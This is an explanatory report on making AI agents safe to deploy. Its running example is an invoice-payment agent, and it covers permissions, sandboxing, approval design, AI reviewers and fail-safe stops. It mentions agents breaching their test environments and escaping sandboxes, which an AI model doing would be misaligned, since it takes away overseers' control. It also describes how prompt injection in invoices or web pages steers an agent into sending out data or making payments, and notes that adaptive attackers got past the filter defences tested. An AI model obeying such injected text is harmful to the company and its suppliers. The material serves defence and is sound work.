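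Some software checks enforce restrictions much more strongly than others. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software firm Coder, describes a scale from 0 (no enforcement) to 4. At level 1, the agent's software is supposed to send its traffic through a filter, but nothing prevents a direct connection. At level 3, the operating system's kernel enforces the restriction, and nobody can reverse it once it applies. The scale dates from March 2026 and is still under community review, but buyers can already use it to ask a supplier what level of enforcement "sandboxed" refers to.

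### Identity and permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and listing it in a trusted register. Other systems then refuse any key that isn't in the register. This makes it harder for an attacker's program to pose as the agent, but it doesn't help if someone manipulates the real agent. A separate identity also lets the company cancel the agent's access without locking out the clerks, and tell from the log whether a clerk or the agent scheduled a payment. The added work is mostly administrative, since somebody has to issue and cancel keys and compare the register with the agents actually running.

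*Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its current task requires, so that a mistake or an attack can't reach anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. The invoice agent's supplier look-up also gives too much access if it can return the whole list. A tool that returns one record at a time would make it much harder for an attacker to collect every supplier's bank details.

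With narrow access, the agent fails at legitimate work nobody foresaw. If an invoice refers to a contract in a folder the agent can't open, a clerk has to handle it. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* points out that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. The company could start with narrow access and widen it when clerks repeatedly report the same obstacle, which is safer than starting with broad access and relying on somebody to remember to reduce it.

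*Short-lived credentials* limit the damage from theft. A credential is a password, key or token that proves who is making a request. If the agent's payment token expires after 15 minutes, a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it, whereas a permanent key would work until somebody noticed the theft. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* suggests keeping credentials out of the agent's reach so that it can't reveal them. Short lifetimes require a service that can issue tokens at any time, because the agent stops if it can't get a new one. They also do little against an attacker who controls the running agent, since the agent can keep requesting new tokens.

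Finally, software should check *authorisation at every request*. The agencies' guidance describes a customer-support agent with a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on its earlier permission decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. These checks would let the company withdraw access at once.

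The check adds a delay and makes the system depend on the service that decides. An invoice can wait a few seconds, or even a few hours if that service fails. The builder of a moving robot may need to keep a local copy of the most important rules, because the robot can't wait for a response.

### The confused deputy

Checking every request still isn't enough if the system verifies only that the agent has permission. In the agencies' procurement scenario from the first section, the attacker who took over a minor tool has no right to alter contracts or approve payments, but the agent does. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, which it carries out with its own access. The requests pass every check because the agent is genuine and its permissions are valid.

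The agencies call this a *confused deputy*, where a party with few privileges gets a trusted agent to act for it. Their guidance also describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to files across the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs.

Least privilege would have prevented this, because installing patches doesn't require permission to delete firewall logs. But if deleting old logs were part of the agent's job, the software would also have to check whether the person asking was allowed to request that.

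Every supplier that sends an invoice could try to use the invoice agent as a confused deputy. A supplier's right to payment normally comes from an order placed by an authorised employee, not from the invoice. The payment tool should therefore look up the order itself, instead of trusting the agent's statement that it found a match, and refuse any payment that an approved, unpaid order doesn't cover. A fraudster would then need to match a real order as well as deceive the agent. Clerks would have to handle bills that have no order, such as electricity, or set up standing orders for them.

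### NIST's paper on agent identity

In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. One of the open problems it covers is the authority an agent exercises on someone else's behalf.

The project would explore five areas:

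- identifying agents, so that access systems can distinguish them from people;
- granting agents rights and enforcing the limits of those rights;
- linking an agent to the user it acts for;
- recording the agent's actions under its own identity;
- tracking where its prompts and data came from.

The last area is directly relevant to the confused deputy problem. If the payment tool has a record that a bank account number came from an outside e-mail rather than from the supplier list, it can reject the payment even if the agent gives convincing reasons for it.

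Most of the standards Booth and colleagues are considering are already used for other software. OAuth tokens give a program specified access. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM automates creating and removing identities across systems, which would help the company close all of a retired agent's accounts. A company can therefore improve its agents' access controls without waiting for a new standard.

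The paper poses the harder problems as questions. How can an organisation set least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do? If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and is the user allowed to see it? The first question is easy to answer for the invoice agent, which needs four tools, but difficult for an assistant that does whatever fifty office workers ask.

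The project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. If a supplier used its own agent to chase payment, the project would cover the invoice company's agent but not the supplier's. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The February paper is useful mainly for its questions, which a company could ask a vendor before buying an agent.

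### Tools, isolation and the network

An *approved tool list* names the tools and versions an agent may use. It stops the agent from choosing a malicious tool with a name similar to a real one, a trick the agencies call squatting. They also warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which can lead them to pass over legitimate ones. The company would have to review each update before adding it to the list, which delays fixes as well as new features.

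Even if each agent has its own list of permitted actions, the combination can be dangerous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organisations to check that their agents can't cause serious harm with the actions available to them collectively. If the company later bought an agent that maintains supplier records, that agent could change a supplier's account details and the payment agent could then send money to the new account, though neither could redirect money alone. The company should keep a person between those two steps.

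*Isolation* means running the agent in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, so that code it runs can't reach the rest of the company's systems. It matters most for agents that write and run programs. NVIDIA says coding agents often have all the permissions of the person using them. Its security team considers it mandatory to block such agents from changing files outside their workspace and from changing configuration files anywhere, because configuration files can start programs outside the sandbox. Running the agent in its own virtual machine provides stronger isolation, but the agent works more slowly and can't use files on the employee's computer until somebody copies them in.

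*Restricted network access* stops an agent from sending data to an attacker's server or giving the attacker remote control. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised blocking all connections by default for higher-risk agents where possible, and allowing only those they need, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This barely limits the invoice agent, which needs only the mailbox, the purchasing system, the supplier list, the payment tool and the service that runs its model. A research agent that has to read unfamiliar websites would be much less useful under the same restriction.

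Both measures can fail through ordinary mistakes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes several breaches by developers' own agents that year to misconfigured test environments and, in OpenAI's case, to a vulnerable proxy that was supposed to control downloads. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary advice, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, its first practice calls for least privilege, single-use computing environments and a monitored gateway for approved connections. An agent that is good at hacking may escape a sandbox that would hold an ordinary program, so organisations should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in these controls frequently.

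An international group of scientists went further in an open letter, asking developers to use strong sandboxes for models capable of hacking, including disconnection from the internet (Global News, *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*). Both leaders of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme signed it. The institute has also published containment guidance by researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre. The guidance explains how organisations can restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong (Kervin, 2026, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*). The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. This flexibility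 makes sense because disconnection suits a laboratory test of a hacking model, but an agent that pays invoices needs a connection to make payments.

Isolation also doesn't limit what an agent does through its permitted connections. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes failures of containment from failures of authority. It counts an incident in which a gym-booking agent interfered with other people's reservations as a failure of authority. A better sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed access to the booking system to do its job. The booking system should have checked whose reservations they were before letting the agent act on them. Similarly, the invoice agent could pay the wrong supplier even if its sandbox worked perfectly.

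### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

Prompt injection works because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions it should follow and material it should only read. A company's rules and a supplier's invoice both reach the model as text.

The damage from an injected instruction depends on what the agent can do next. SC Media's article uses programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker can plant text in the untrusted content that makes such an agent send the private data out. A related guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, recommends that an agent do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The invoice agent does all three, so it would comply only if a person released every payment.

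Most evidence of the danger still comes from research demonstrations, but attempts are appearing on the open web. SC Media cites a Google study of a large archive of web pages, which found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

One defence is to filter suspicious text or train the model to ignore it. According to SC Media, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 such defences, and human attackers who adapted their methods got past all of them. Filters are still worth using because they stop careless attacks with little effort. But their success against a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that they would stop a determined fraudster.

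Another approach is to assume that someone may mislead the model and to keep powerful tools away from the part that could be misled. In Willison's *Dual LLM* pattern, one model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while a second model uses tools without ever seeing that text. Ordinary software passes the results between them, so an instruction hidden in the text can affect what the first model reports but can't directly control the second.

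CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, adds stricter control over actions. The model proposes an action, and ordinary software outside the model decides whether to allow it. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), this software issues a temporary, single-use pass for one specific operation, such as reading one named file. The paper concludes that an injected instruction therefore cannot give the agent extra privileges.

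That claim is strong but narrow. Suppose the software issues a pass to pay supplier 118 the amount on its invoice. Hidden text can't redirect the payment to supplier 119, but it might still make the reading model output €1,900 instead of €400. The agent would then have permission to make the payment, but the amount would be wrong. The order check described earlier would catch the error if the order was for €400, so the two safeguards work better together.

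For the invoice agent, the company could use a simple version of this separation. A model without tools reads each invoice and fills in four fields: supplier number, order number, amount and due date. Fixed software rejects any other output, takes the bank account from the supplier list and checks the order. A hidden request to pay an account that isn't on the list fails because the model has no field for a bank account. Hidden text could still make the model report another listed supplier's number, but the software would block the payment unless that supplier had a matching order.

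But honest suppliers also write notes that don't fit into four fields, such as "please deduct last month's credit" or "half of this is already paid". The original agent could often deal with these notes, while the restricted version has to pass the invoice to a clerk.

A fair comparison therefore needs to measure both successful attacks and completed work. Suppose the company tests both versions on 200 honest invoices and 50 with hidden instructions. The original handles 196 honest invoices correctly but follows four of the hidden instructions. The restricted version handles 186 correctly and follows none. That is a drop of 5 percentage points, or about 90 of the agent's 1,800 invoices a week, which would take clerks seven and a half hours at five minutes each. The company would probably accept the extra work, since an attacker could keep reusing even one instruction that succeeded.

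Even if none of 50 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). Inspecting the code gives a better reason for trust, as it does with the rule for holding payments, because a programmer can confirm that the code pays only accounts on the supplier list, whatever the invoice contains.

Large companies may find the full designs harder to adopt. SC Media reports that CaMeL has no production-grade version and that no mainstream agent software has adopted it or the Dual LLM pattern. Until that changes, operators have to combine simpler separation with the access limits above and plan for some attacks to succeed.

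### How much money is at risk?

Caps on spending and speed limit the loss when other safeguards fail. Suppose the payment tool lets the agent schedule at most €40,000 an hour, and the company needs two hours to notice a problem and stop the agent. The most it can put at risk is

€40,000 an hour × 2 hours = €80,000.

| Cap per hour | Time to notice and stop | Most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 2 hours | €80,000 |
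| €20,000 | 2 hours | €40,000 |
| €40,000 | 1 hour | €40,000 |
| €20,000 | 1 hour | €20,000 |

Halving either the cap or the response time halves the exposure, but the company should probably try halving the response time first. Once clerks handle the invoices above €2,000, the agent's normal payments average less than €19,000 an hour. A cap of €40,000 leaves room for a busy morning, but a cap of €20,000 would often delay legitimate payments at the end of the month. Halving the response time doesn't delay legitimate payments, though it requires a good alert and somebody available to act on it.

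The cap has to apply to any 60-minute period, not to each hour on the clock. If it resets on the hour, a faulty agent could schedule €40,000 at 9:59, another €40,000 after 10:00 and another after 11:00, for a total of €120,000 in little more than an hour.

The company's other limits make some of these losses less likely. The agent can't schedule more than €5,000 a week for one supplier without approval, so a fraudster who controls a single supplier's account would fall far short of €80,000 unless a clerk approved more. The hourly cap matters more for failures that affect many suppliers at once, such as a misread currency. Payments also wait 24 hours before they leave, so whoever stops the agent can still prevent the €80,000 loss, but only if they also cancel the payments already in the queue.

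A cap on the number of actions helps even when the actions don't involve payments. If the company allows 100 supplier look-ups an hour, about twice what the agent needs, an attacker would need 30 hours to collect the bank details of 3,000 suppliers. The drawback is that the agent recovers more slowly after an outage, when it has a backlog to clear.

The two-hour response time is the least certain figure in this calculation. If nobody noticed a problem for a 40-hour week, the hourly cap would allow €1.6 million in payments. A weekly cap of €900,000 would lower that limit and still exceed the agent's normal weekly total of less than €760,000. Neither cap would stop a fraudster who takes €400 a week, because payments that small look like ordinary business. Somebody has to compare what the company paid for with what it received to find them.

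## When should a human approve, supervise or take over?

A person can approve an agent's action beforehand, watch the agent at work and step in, or check the results afterwards, for example by comparing payments with deliveries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend control points at all three stages. Each kind of oversight makes different demands on the person and suits different actions.

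| | Approval before the action | Supervision with power to interrupt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The action can wait, and the person has minutes for each case | The person can notice, understand and act before the harm becomes permanent | Days or weeks |
| Information | The proposed action, with evidence from outside the agent | A live view of the work, with alerts | Complete records and the results of the actions |
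| Skill | Judging a single case | Recognising abnormal behaviour and doing the task by hand | Finding patterns across many cases |
| Authority | Refusing the action | Stopping the system at once | Changing the rules and correcting past actions |
| Suitable actions | Few, with a high impact or hard to undo | Many, with a period in which someone can reverse them | Many, small and easy to correct |
| Invoice agent | A payment that takes a supplier's weekly total above €5,000 | Ordinary payments during their 24 hours in the queue | A monthly comparison of payments and deliveries |

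The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent misled by hidden text in an invoice is unlikely to ask for approval of the resulting payment.

Authority is easy to overlook. At the invoice company a clerk can cancel a payment, but only the head of accounts or her deputy can suspend the agent. If both are in a meeting when a clerk notices a misread currency, the agent keeps scheduling payments until the meeting ends. The company could let any clerk pause the agent and require the head of accounts to restart it. (The next section covers systems that stop without a human.)

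### A supervisor with little to do

Supervision is probably the hardest of the three to do well. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. One Uber employee, the operator, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published the official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

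The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and ignored her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, partly to avoid braking hard for false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. But the car alerted the operator only when that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

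The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB identifies her distraction as the probable cause and estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

Uber had also made her job harder. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars to record events while the first watched the road. The remaining operator had to do both, which occasionally meant looking away from the road at a tablet. She had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

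During tests, Uber also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car, because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a crash dummy. With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only safeguard when avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber's software allowed.

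When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Why attention fades

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. The research it cites found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so human supervision can become less effective as a system becomes more reliable.

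Over-trust, or automation bias, also affects approval. Unlike a complacent clerk, who doesn't open the invoice, a biased clerk opens it and sees that the amount differs from the order, but assumes the agent had a good reason. MDDI lists this bias among the obstacles to holding people accountable for what agents do, since a clerk who defers to the agent isn't really making the decision.

Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong. A clerk watching its 45 payments an hour would see a wrong one about every two hours, and could be right 99% of the time by approving everything without looking.

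### How long does a takeover take?

When an automated car asks drivers to resume control, they take 2.72 seconds on average overall, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). Average times in the literature range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times run from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so they don't include completing the manoeuvre.

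Much of the variation in take-over time depends on how long drivers have. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes one experiment in which people braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another in which people with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. It also cites a review of 25 studies in which drivers who had 3 seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, while those who had 7 seconds took 3.04.

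A driver can take over quickly but badly. Liang and colleagues report that drivers tend to overreact when they have very little time, but may treat very early requests as false alarms. Some drivers also need far longer than the average to take over. According to one earlier review, less than 7 seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. At 45 mph, a car travels about 200 metres in 10 seconds. The long-range radar on Uber's car reached 180 metres, so at that speed it couldn't have given 10 seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle.

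Given these figures, an earlier alert would have helped little in Tempe. If the car had sounded an alert as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the operator had reacted in 0.87 seconds, she would have had a third of a second left, but the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. She could respond to an alert, but the emergency left too little time for an operator who wasn't already watching.

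Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies to find out what affects takeover time. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't using a handheld device or doing another visual task, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers also took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request. Almost all the studies used simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that results in real cars can differ substantially.

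Office work resembles these experiments even less, but two of the findings are easy to apply there. The invoice company could rehearse stopping the agent, and it could have urgent alerts ring somebody's phone instead of turning a box red on an unwatched screen. The 24-hour queue gives a clerk far more time to respond than a driver gets, as long as somebody checks it.

### How people supervise software agents

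Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most detailed data on how people supervise software agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

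Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the data don't show whether users stopped harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, so the figures don't prove that individual users become more trusting.

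Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans were involved less often on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

These figures are self-reported and cover only one developer's models. Claude, the model under study, also classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. The researchers also couldn't see every check that customers made afterwards, so the true share of actions with human review could be higher.

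Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That could mean that the agent usually proposes sensible actions, that users click without reading, or both. To tell these apart, a company would need to include some requests it knows are wrong and count how many of them users approve.

The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic considers such questions an important form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The questions are a useful addition to fixed approval rules. The invoice agent could be allowed to ask a clerk about any payment, but not to skip an approval that the rules require.

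### The review load of the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company wants a person to check every payment, including those for the invoices that clerks process themselves. If each request puts the evidence in one place, a check might take three minutes instead of the five assumed earlier. Checking all 2,000 would then take

2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a week,

or two and a half full-time clerks. Checking a selected 10% would take 10 hours. These 200 would include the 60 payments a week that the approval rule already holds.

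With selective checking, safety depends heavily on which payments the rule selects:

wrong payments stopped = wrong payments selected × share that the clerk recognises.

The table assumes that 20 of the 2,000 payments are wrong, and that a clerk recognises 90% of wrong payments when checking 200 a week but only 60% when clerks have to check all 2,000. All these figures are hypothetical.

| Payments checked | Hours a week | Wrong payments among them | Share recognised | Wrong payments stopped |
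|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| 200 at random | 10 | About 2 | 90% | About 2 |
| 160 chosen by risk, 40 at random | 10 | About 16 | 90% | About 14 |

The third arrangement does better than checking everything because clerks are assumed to become less attentive when they check every payment. If they still recognised 90% when checking all 2,000 payments, they would stop 18. The company should therefore measure how accuracy changes with workload before relying on this advantage.

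In the third arrangement, perfect clerks would stop only about two more wrong payments, because they can't stop the four or so that the rule doesn't select. The rule therefore needs an owner, a test and protection against unauthorised changes, just as the payment limits do. The company could test it on known errors and frauds from past years and count how many it selects. The agencies also suggest giving priority to cases in which a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action.

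The 40 random checks are needed because past cases can't reveal a kind of fraud that nobody has noticed. They come from the 1,840 payments that the risk rule didn't select, four of which are wrong. At that rate, a clerk would find a wrong payment about every three months, so a month without one is weak evidence that the rule works. Random checks also make it harder for a fraudster who has learned the rule to avoid review completely.

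### Can another AI do the checking?

A second model could check all 2,000 payments, a task that might bore a human reviewer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. They suggest requiring approval from several agents when the stakes are moderate, and from a human as well when the stakes are high.

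Willison, the programmer who coined the term "lethal trifecta", supports replacing constant human approval with Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses an AI reviewer. He argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He also worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

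The main objection to AI reviewers is that similar models may make the same mistakes. A second model, like a second control channel in an aircraft, adds much less protection if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of wrong payments. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, it lets through two of the 20 wrong payments. But suppose half of the agent's errors have a cause that also misleads the reviewer, such as an unusual layout or hidden text that both models read. The reviewer then misses all ten of these and one of the other ten, so 11 get through.

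The evidence doesn't show how large this overlap is. The agencies' guidance doesn't measure how often a second agent catches the first one's errors, and its scenario of agents accepting other agents' made-up output as true is hypothetical. The 11% that Willison cites shows that an AI reviewer can miss a substantial share of cases, but not whether the reviewer and the agent failed for the same reasons.

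An operator can measure how much the agent's weaknesses overlap with the reviewer's. The invoice company could collect 50 mistakes that its agent made in tests and ask staff to create another 50 wrong payments. If the reviewer misses 20 of the agent's mistakes but only five of the staff's, the two models probably share weaknesses. The company should also check that both sets are equally difficult.

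A reviewer model from another developer may reduce the overlap, but giving the reviewer different information is probably more reliable. A reviewer that sees only the order, the delivery record and the proposed payment can't follow an instruction hidden in the invoice. If a simple comparison is enough, ordinary software is better still.

The reviewer's authority matters as much as its accuracy. For now, the company should let it add payments to the clerk's queue but not remove any that the rules put there. With that limit, a shared mistake only removes the extra protection, whereas if the reviewer could release payments, the same mistake would send money to the wrong account. The clerk should also decide before seeing the reviewer's opinion, because a note saying "checked, no problems" encourages automation bias.

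### A request that a person can judge

A clerk can't do much with a message that reads "Payment 4471 requires approval. Continue?" The table shows a better request, with invented details.

| Part of the request | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €1,850 to supplier 118 | The clerk knows exactly what approval will do. |
| Reason for the hold | The supplier's total this week would be €6,150, compared with about €1,900 in a normal week. | The clerk knows where to look first. |
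| Evidence | Links to the invoice, the approved order and the signed delivery note | The clerk can check the payment without relying on the agent's account. |
| Question | Did the company order and receive all four deliveries this week? | The clerk has something specific to find out. |
| Choices | Release, reject, or pass to the head of accounts | A clerk who is unsure doesn't have to guess. |
| Deadline | Due on Friday. Without an answer, the payment stays held and the deputy gets an alert on Thursday. | Silence never releases money, and an honest supplier doesn't go unpaid unnoticed. |

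The software should fill in the details in an approval request from the company's records, because a misled agent writing the request could describe a fraudulent payment as routine. The agent may add a comment, but the request should label it as the agent's and show it below the evidence.

Each approval request should cover one decision. If a clerk has to approve 30 payments with a single click, she will probably check the first few and trust the rest. Splitting one payment into five approvals for technical steps, such as opening a record or reading a file, uses up her attention on things that can't do harm.

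The number of requests has to match the time available to check them. If a busy month produces 400 requests a week and the clerk still has only 10 hours, each check gets 90 seconds instead of three minutes. The company should add staff or let payments wait, and revise the selection rule if the increase lasts. Praising clerks for clearing the queue quickly encourages them to skip reading the requests.

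Before launch, the company could give two clerks 30 sample payment requests, ten of them wrong, and ask for a decision and a reason for each. If the clerks approve several of the wrong payments, the company should find out what information they were missing. If they still can't identify the wrong payments when the requests include that information, human approval won't make that kind of payment safe, and the company should stop the agent from making it.

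## How should the system fail, stop and undo its actions?

Sometimes the whole system has to stop, not just refuse a single payment, because a part has failed, conditions have moved outside the operational design domain, or somebody has noticed a problem. Designers therefore need a *safe state*, a condition of acceptably low risk that the system can enter and hold when it can't continue.

Switching off a table saw often makes it safe, but a drone that loses power falls. Switching off the invoice agent stops it from scheduling more payments to fraudsters, but also leaves valid invoices unread and honest suppliers unpaid. Payments already in the queue still go out after 24 hours, because the payment tool sends them without the agent. In a safe state, therefore, the tool rejects new requests from the agent and holds the queue, and a clerk gets a list of unpaid invoices in order of due date.

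### Ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column applies them loosely to software.

| Category | What the machine does | Where it suits | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the moving parts at once | Parts that quickly come to rest by themselves | The company cancels the agent's access, even halfway through an invoice. |
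| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts the power | A heavy blade that would keep spinning without a brake | The agent gets 30 seconds to finish the current invoice, then loses access. |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | A robot arm holding a load | The agent pauses but keeps its access. |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which remove power, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Similarly, a paused agent that keeps its access could start acting again, so this kind of pause suits routine maintenance but not a suspected attack.

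Something also has to trigger the stop. In *run-time assurance*, a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes a design in which a complex function, such as a learned flight planner, normally controls the aircraft while a monitor compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits. When the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch passes control to a recovery function, which might level the wings and climb. The monitor, switch and recovery function are simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, so they don't have to prove that the planner is always right.

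The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at v = 2 metres a second, takes t = 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slows by a = 2 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres.

A monitor that reacts only when an obstacle is one metre away reacts too late, while one that reacts at five metres will stop the robot whenever somebody walks past. The monitor also needs its own sensors, because if it shares them with the planner, one fault can give both of them wrong data.

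IEEE 7009 is a 2024 standard on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Its stated scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a poor result. A rating on that scale is more informative than a statement that the system has an emergency stop. The invoice company could run a similar test by cutting the agent's connections to the bank, the supplier list and the model one at a time, and counting how many payments go out and how many invoices go missing after each cut.

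### A car that moved when it should have stayed still

SAE's classification of driving automation calls a vehicle's fallback a *minimal risk condition*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, had five grades of fallback for malfunctions, based on how well the car could still drive. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With worse faults, it returned to the depot, pulled over at the roadside, or slowed to a stop away from intersections. If it lost its main driving functions, it stopped quickly in its lane. A separate system chose what to do after a collision.

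On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) gave the California regulator a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The collision system located the impact using tracking data from just before it. The car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg then, so the system wrongly placed her at the car's side. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. The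 car stopped again only after her body had resisted its movement and one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others.

Cruise told the federal regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. The update fixes the known case, but the choice of fallback still depends on the car classifying a collision correctly.

Koopman recommends a more general safeguard, a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to design cars that cleared the lane quickly. On a city street, a few seconds' delay usually does much less harm than driving with a person underneath, although pulling over reduces the risk of a second crash and a car stopped on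 a railway crossing shouldn't wait long. After an impact, a car should therefore stay still by default until it has good evidence that moving won't endanger anyone.

### Cars that waited when they should have moved

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis ran into trouble because they waited for remote help. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation and wait for the reply before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog.

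In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars waited at dark signals.

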